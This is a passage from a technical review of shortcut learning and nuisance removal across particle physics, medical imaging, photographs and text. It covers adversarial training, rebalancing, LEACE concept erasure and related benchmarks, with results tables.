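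McEneaney and Vossen (2023), in *Domain-Adversarial Graph Neural Networks for Λ Hyperon Identification with CLAS12*, used domain-adversarial training to identify Λ hyperons at Jefferson Lab's CLAS12 experiment, which fires electrons at a hydrogen target. Λ hyperons decay to a proton and a pion, producing a peak in the pair's invariant mass at 1.116 GeV. The network treated the particles in each event as points in a graph. The main classifier learned from 140,000 simulated events, and the adversary received those plus about 140,000 real ones.

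The ordinary network increased the purity of the Λ sample (the fraction of it that is signal) by a factor of 1.95. The factor was 1.82 with the adversary, so adapting the network to real data brought no gain on this measure.

One possible reason is that the two samples contained different proportions of signal. McEneaney and Vossen made half of the simulated events signal, while the real data had a much larger background. If the samples were the same size and only 10% of the real events were signal, an event that looked like a Λ would be five times as likely to come from the simulated sample as from the real one, even with a perfect simulation. The adversary would then penalise the network for representing the difference between signal and background, which it was supposed to learn. Developers can't avoid this by applying the adversary separately to signal and background, because the real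 events aren't labelled.

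## Medical images, photographs and text

Outside physics, developers usually know less about the nuisance and have less data to separate it from the class. Physicists can calculate the mass of every jet and simulate particles at any mass missing from the training data. A medical scan may come with the hospital's name but not the scanner's settings, and a photograph rarely comes with a label for its background.

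Some combinations of class and nuisance are also rare. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Of these, 1,423 show a chest tube, a common treatment for a collapsed lung, but only 170 show a tube without a collapsed lung. A classifier can learn only from those 170 images that a tube is not itself a sign of a collapsed lung.

A hospital usually needs a classifier that stays accurate when the link between the nuisance and the diagnosis changes, whereas a peak search needs a score that is independent of mass within the background. A classifier can meet the hospital's need even if its internal representation still reveals the nuisance.

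### Medical images with planted shortcuts

Medical researchers have used adversarial training for several years. Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, used it to reduce the influence of variables such as age and sex. Dinsdale and colleagues (2021) used it to remove the effects of differences between MRI scanners.

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared an adversary with other defences on three public datasets:

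- Handwritten digits, which the network had to sort into 0–4 and 5–9. The nuisance was whether the writing was thin or thick.
- Chest X-rays, in which it had to detect fluid around the lungs. The nuisance was the patient's sex.
- Eye scans, in which it had to detect drusen, small deposits under the retina. The nuisance was a filter that Müller and Berens applied to imitate noise from a scanner.

The training images were selected so that the nuisance matched the label 95% of the time. For example, 95% of the chest X-rays showed either a man with fluid or a woman without it. A classifier that used only the patient's sex would be right for 95% of these images, half of a balanced test set, and 5% of a test set with the correlation reversed.

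Most of the networks summarised each image in four numbers, two for predicting the diagnosis and two for predicting the nuisance. The loss penalised dependence between the two pairs, measured by distance correlation, mutual information or maximum mean discrepancy. The adversarial network used gradient reversal to remove the nuisance from a single representation.

Müller and Berens trained each version with and without rebalancing, a form of planing that repeats images with a rare combination of diagnosis and nuisance instead of weighting them. After training, they tested how well a probe could recover the nuisance from the numbers used for the diagnosis, by comparing each image with its 30 nearest neighbours. Chance accuracy for the probe is 50%.

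| Method | X-ray AUC, balanced | X-ray AUC, reversed | Sex recovered | Eye AUC, balanced | Eye AUC, reversed | Filter recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.79 | 0.46 | 85% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 84% |
| Rebalancing only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 67% | 0.96 | 0.90 | 80% |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 69% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 76% |
| Adversary, rebalanced | 0.85 | 0.72 | 61% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 65% |
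| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 76% | 0.95 | 0.88 | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.88 | 0.85 | 54% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 52% | 0.97 | 0.97 | 53% |
| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.86 | 0.84 | 50% | 0.98 | 0.97 | 54% |
| Mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.94 | 0.82 | 88% |
| Mean discrepancy, rebalanced | 0.82 | 0.77 | 60% | 0.97 | 0.93 | 96% |

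On the chest X-rays, rebalancing alone did about as well as any other method. Its AUC on the reversed test was 0.84, compared with 0.85 for the best methods, and each figure varied by several hundredths between training runs. But the probe still recovered the patient's sex from the rebalanced network 67% of the time, and planing has the same limitation with jets.

Removing the leftover information seems to have helped on the eye scans. Rebalancing alone reached an AUC of 0.90 on the reversed test, with a standard deviation of 0.09 between runs. Adding distance correlation raised the AUC to 0.98, with almost no variation between runs. On the digits, the same combination raised the AUC on the reversed test from 0.88 to 0.98.

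### Why some penalties failed

The distance correlation penalty did little for the chest X-rays without rebalancing. One likely reason is that the diagnosis and the nuisance were strongly related in the training data. If two labels are each split evenly and match 95% of the time, they share 0.71 bits of information. If one pair of numbers predicts the first label perfectly and another pair predicts the second, the two pairs must share at least as much, so the penalty works against correct predictions. Rebalancing removes this conflict by making the labels independent. Particle physicists avoid it by applying the penalty only to background events.

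This cannot be the whole explanation, because the mutual information penalty worked well without rebalancing. Training with that penalty was much slower, taking 52 minutes on the chest X-rays, compared with 14 for distance correlation and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing. On the digits, it took more than eight hours, compared with about a minute for ordinary training.

Maximum mean discrepancy was a poor choice for this task. It measures whether two sets of numbers have the same distribution, so it is zero if the second pair of numbers is an exact copy of the first, even though the two pairs are then completely dependent. It does not measure dependence when used in this way, which is a simpler explanation than Müller and Berens's suggestion that the method may be too sensitive to how the features are distributed. With rebalancing, the probe recovered the filter from 96% of eye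 scans, more than after ordinary training.

The representation has only two numbers, and a nearest-neighbour probe can find most nonlinear patterns in so few. The probe results near 50% are therefore more convincing than they would be for a large representation. The small size also limits how far the results apply, since most image classifiers use representations with hundreds of numbers.

### Weaker correlations and new hospitals

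The benefit of these defences depends on how strong the shortcut is. For the digits, no method improved much on ordinary training until the share of matching labels rose above 85%. At 98%, the best methods raised the AUC on the reversed test by 0.25 to 0.30. For the eye scans, improvements began at around 90% and reached 0.4 to 0.5 at 98%. The adversary was less reliable at the strongest correlations. On the chest X-rays, its performance worsened above 90% unless it was combined with rebalancing.

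Correlations this strong occur in practice. Müller and Berens describe a widely used collection of COVID-19 X-rays in which nearly all the positive cases came from one source and the negative cases from other hospitals. Networks trained on it relied on text markers and image borders. However, such a collection has many shortcuts, while the benchmark had one known nuisance, which took two values and was recorded for every training image.

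In practice, moving a model to a new hospital also changes more than one correlation. Yang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, found that correcting demographic shortcuts could make a model fair on data like its training data, but this fairness often did not carry over to new hospitals. Models that encoded less demographic information tended to be fairer at the new hospitals.

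### Photographs and the problem of missing labels

In 2020, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that tests image classifiers on kinds of images absent from their training data. They found that well-tuned ordinary training did about as well as methods designed to handle such images, including adversarial ones. Delzer and Bender report that later benchmarks have also given mixed results (*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, 2026).

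Corrections have worked better when developers knew the shortcut and could identify the images that contradicted it. Waterbirds, a standard test, is a set of composite photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. Researchers report accuracy for the group the classifier handles worst, which is usually one of the rare combinations, such as a water bird on land.

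Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods with little training data and a very strong shortcut that was also present in the validation data. Two were established: group DRO, which trains the network to do well on whichever group currently has the highest loss, and deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the last layer on a small balanced sample. The other three used explanations of the network's decisions to find and suppress the shortcut.

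Explanation-based methods generally did better. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation was the most consistent. It edits images slightly to change the network's decision and adds the edited images to the training set. For instance, if removing a watermark changes the predicted class, the network can learn from the edited image to ignore the watermark.

The other four methods needed group labels for at least some of the images. Delzer and Bender tried to produce these labels automatically by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each decision, but this worked poorly when the shortcut was complex or the rare groups were very small.

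Small groups also made it hard to choose settings. If only five of 200 validation images show water birds on land, each one accounts for 20 percentage points of that group's accuracy. Physicists can usually avoid this problem by simulating more background.

### When suppressing one shortcut exposes another

Photographs often contain several shortcuts, and suppressing one can lower accuracy on images where another is misleading. Researchers call this the "Whac-a-Mole" effect. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) explains it with a linear model in which each feature raises or lowers the score of the correct class.

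Suppose a bird's shape adds 2 votes for the correct class. The background adds 3 votes if it matches the label and subtracts 3 if it doesn't, and a watermark adds or subtracts 2.5 in the same way. An image with a helpful background and a misleading watermark gets 2 + 3 − 2.5 = 2.5 votes, so the classifier gets it right. If training removes the influence of the background, the image gets 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 votes, and the classifier gets it wrong.

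In this example, the classifier's weight on the watermark has not changed, but the background no longer offsets the error the watermark causes. By contrast, in one of Khani and Liang's linear examples, removing one unwanted feature increased the weight on another. A test that reports only accuracy may not distinguish these two effects.

In Alavi's model, the worst case never gets worse as training covers more shortcuts. When both the background and the watermark are misleading, for example, removing the background shortcut raises an image's total from 2 − 3 − 2.5 = −3.5 votes to −0.5. Developers need to remove only enough shortcuts for the bird's shape to outweigh all the remaining ones combined.

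Alavi tested this on composite bird photographs in which the background matched the label 95% of the time and the watermark matched it 90% of the time. Alavi trained some networks on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, some on images with randomly changed watermarks, and some on images with both edits.

| Edits in training | Accuracy when only the background misleads | Accuracy when only the watermark misleads | Worst-group accuracy |
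|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 97.3% | 66.5% |
| Background | – | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| Watermark | 86.2% | – | 85.8% |
| Both | – | – | 98.2% |

Covering either shortcut alone greatly improved accuracy on the worst group but lowered it on images where only the other shortcut was misleading. This drop was much larger for photographs of cats and dogs with eight artificial shortcuts. Covering four of them lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points on images where only shortcuts among the other four were misleading.

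Methods that do not edit images can have the same problem. UrbanCars is a test in which both the background and a second object are correlated with the type of car. Just Train Twice gives more weight to images that an earlier network misclassified. Alavi found that it closed the accuracy gap caused by the background but widened the gap caused by the second object to 16.4 percentage points.

### The quality of the edits

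The edits in these bird tests were exact because Alavi had assembled the images from separate parts. In practice, an automatic editor may change the object as well as the background. Worst-group accuracy for networks trained with background edits alone fell from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edited training images showed the wrong kind of bird for their label. Networks trained with both kinds of edits tolerated more errors.

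Generated edits were also less useful than exact ones, even when they left the object intact. On UrbanCars, worst-group accuracy was 94.1% with exact edits, 86.9% with the best method that used group labels, and 72.0% with edits from a generative model. The generative model rarely damaged the object, but on the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14–43% of the accepted edits changed the true background category.

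### Shortcuts that disappear together

Suppressing one shortcut can also weaken others. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found this for traces that cameras and image software leave in pixels, such as the effects of JPEG compression, resizing and the camera model. People can barely see these traces, but a network can use them because different subjects tend to be photographed and processed differently. In one large web collection, for example, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

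Stojnić and colleagues tested the cause by giving each class of images in a standard dataset its own JPEG setting and varying how often its images used that setting. Networks trained with stronger correlations between class and setting encoded more information about compression and recognised ordinary images less well. They also became better at detecting resizing and some camera properties, although only compression had been correlated with class.

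Stojnić and colleagues then added a linear layer to networks that had already been trained. They trained the layer to keep its output close to the original representation while preventing an adversary from predicting the JPEG setting from that output. This made a range of networks less sensitive to JPEG compression, and also to other processing and the camera used. The networks recognised ordinary objects as well as before or slightly better.

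These results probably differ from Alavi's because compression, resizing and cameras all affect fine pixel detail, so a network can detect them with some of the same internal features. A background and a watermark have little in common. The corrected networks also often did better on drawings and distorted images, but the correction sometimes hurt networks that had not been very sensitive to begin with.

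The adversary and the probes for these traces were linear, so the results do not rule out nonlinear leakage. A separate test measured whether compression still affected which images the network treated as similar, which is more relevant to how people use the network. The traces are also not always a nuisance, since networks more sensitive to them were better at detecting AI-generated images.

### Removing a cue inside the network

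Developers can also try to remove a shortcut from a trained network's internal layers. In *Inference Dynamics*, Wang and Lu (2026) tested how late in the network this is still possible. They ran a classifier on an original image and on a copy without the shortcut, such as a bird with its background replaced. At each layer, they replaced the original run's internal values at the shortcut's location with those from the copy, then checked whether the prediction changed to match the copy's.

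This worked well in early layers but typically stopped working 57–66% of the way through the network, because information about the shortcut had spread to other locations. The claim in the paper's subtitle that classifiers "keep using visual cues after they are removed" refers to removing a cue from part of an internal layer. A classifier that receives only the edited image has no record of the original cue.

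Wang and Lu used this result to choose a layer for each image and replace the affected values there. On Waterbirds, their method had a worst-group accuracy of 93.8%, compared with 91.4% using one fixed layer for all images, 91.0% for Group DRO and 75.8% for ordinary training. On UrbanCars, it had 77.3%, compared with 73.9% using a fixed layer, 68.9% for Group DRO and 47.7% for ordinary training.

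They also measured how far the prediction after correction was from the prediction without the shortcut, as a fraction of the distance before correction. On Waterbirds, this fraction was 0.14 for their method and 0.64 for Group DRO, so a network can become much more accurate on the worst group while still depending heavily on the background. An uncorrected network should score 1 by this definition, but the paper gives 0.89, so the figures are more useful for comparing methods than as exact fractions.

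The method needs matched images with and without the shortcut for training, and a mask showing the shortcut's location in each new image. It therefore suits background shortcuts better than scanner effects, which extend across the whole image.

### Linear concept erasure

A different way to edit a trained network is to remove everything that a linear classifier could use to predict the nuisance. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived a formula that does this with the smallest possible average squared change to the representation. For a representation x with mean μ, the edited version is

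r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

W rescales the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the directions in which the groups' averages then differ (a single direction if there are two groups). W⁺ reverses the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x. Developers need nuisance labels to calculate W, P and μ, but can then apply the formula to new examples without labels.

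After this edit, every group has the same average representation. Belrose and colleagues proved that linear predictors of the nuisance can do no better than a constant guess, under any convex loss, exactly when these averages are equal. With a convex loss, the average loss over a group is never lower than the loss at the group's average prediction. A linear predictor has the same average prediction for every group when their average representations are equal, so always guessing that average does at least as well.

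The guarantee covers only averages. Suppose a representation consists of one number, which is 0 for everyone in group A and either −1 or 1, equally often, for people in group B. Both groups average 0, so the formula leaves the number unchanged. But a nonlinear probe can square it and identify the group every time, and a cut at 0.5 accepts half of group B and nobody from group A. Similarly, a jet tagger's average score can be the same at every mass, yet a cut on the score can distort the background's mass distribution.

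The guarantee is also exact only for the data used to calculate the edit. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the representation, unless developers know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, a representation could contain the nuisance in encrypted form.

### What erasure does to a second task

Belrose and colleagues tested the method on short biographies labelled with each person's gender and profession. They removed gender from the representation produced by BERT, a language model, and measured how well a linear classifier then predicted profession. They also compared the shares of men and women in each profession whom the classifier identified correctly, and measured the typical gap across professions.

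| Classifier | Accuracy | Difference between men and women |
|---|---|---|
| Before erasure | 79.3% | 0.198 |
| After erasure | 77.3% | 0.084 |
| After erasure, classifier retrained | 78.1% | 0.158 |

Retraining the classifier undid about two-thirds of the reduction in the difference, probably because the method makes men and women the same on average over the whole dataset but not within each profession.

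He and colleagues proved that this kind of leakage is unavoidable when the nuisance is associated with the task. In their data, 88% of chest X-rays with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Suppose a linear score averages a for images without a collapsed lung and b for images with one, whether or not there is a tube. The average score is then 0.77(b − a) higher for images with a tube than for images without one.

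LEACE forces this difference to be zero. Either a equals b, so the average score does not depend on the diagnosis, or the average score depends on the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. The same kind of conflict produces the bound on accuracy when base rates are unequal.

A standard privacy test can miss the leakage. After LEACE, probes could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. But a probe without access to the diagnosis predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone, which has an AUC of about 0.89, so the representation seemed to reveal nothing extra. The same happened in face photographs, where He and colleagues tested 85 pairs of attributes with four networks.

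Their alternative, TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. This is a weaker, linear version of the condition p(s | z, y) = p(s | y). TC-LEACE recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers lost with LEACE. Leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's, so the results show a gain in accuracy more than in privacy.

Erasing a concept from every layer of a network can worsen the network's predictions if they depend on that concept. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from every layer of several language models. They worked from the first layer to the last because editing one layer changes the inputs to the next. In a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, the prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left the error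 at 0.69.

### Shortcuts in text

Of these tests, Elazar and Goldberg's work on tweets comes closest to testing for a writer's dialect. After adversarial training, a probe could still recover race labels, which had been estimated partly from the tweets' language. Most other studies of text measure accuracy on examples that contradict a shortcut, not whether the classifier is independent of it.

MNLI is a standard dataset for classifying whether one sentence follows from another. When two sentences in a pair share many words, the second usually does follow from the first, so a network can do well by counting shared words. In comments labelled for toxicity, the shortcut may be a word that refers to a group of people.

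*Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) proposed a method that needs no labels for the shortcut. The method first trains a small network and treats the examples it gets wrong as contradicting the shortcut. For every other example, the main network trains on a mix of that example's representation and the representation of a contradicting example with the same label, with the contradicting example making up at most half. The network therefore has to rely more on what the two examples have in common.

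The table gives accuracy on test sets where the usual shortcut fails (first three rows) or on minority groups (last two rows). FEVER involves checking claims, QQP involves finding duplicate questions, and FDCL18 contains tweets labelled for abuse.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Group DRO | Interpolated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 62.4% | 72.5% | 75.6% |
| FEVER | 55.9% | 64.1% | 68.7% |
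| QQP | 33.8% | 52.9% | 56.9% |
| FDCL18 | 35.6% | 57.3% | 61.2% |
| CivilComments | 63.5% | 69.5% | 73.9% |

The accuracy of 33.8% on QQP is worse than random guessing between two answers, which suggests that the ordinary network relied heavily on the shortcut. Correcting this lowered accuracy only slightly on data like the training data, for example from 84.9% with ordinary training to 84.6% with interpolated learning on MNLI. On FDCL18, interpolated learning lowered average accuracy more, from 81.3% to 78.8%, though Group DRO lowered it further, to 76.2%.

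Editing the text has helped less so far. Alavi trained a network on MNLI with 12 kinds of automatic rewriting and tested it on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat the word-overlap shortcut. Accuracy rose from 59.0% to 64.7%. Using all 12 worked at least as well as trying to select the ones that targeted the network's mistakes.

If developers can mark which parts of an input are irrelevant, they can penalise the network for responding to those parts. The usual penalty is the squared size of the score's gradient with respect to the marked parts. Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, found that this gradient can change sharply after a tiny change to the input, so a small value at one training example does not guarantee that the network ignores the marked parts. They therefore penalise the largest gradient found near each example. In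 tests on images and text, this reduced errors by about 20% compared with earlier methods of this kind and could work with only a fifth of the training examples marked.

Marking works for a watermark or a particular word, but it is much harder for a dialect, which can affect vocabulary, spelling and grammar throughout a text, including the words the classifier needs.
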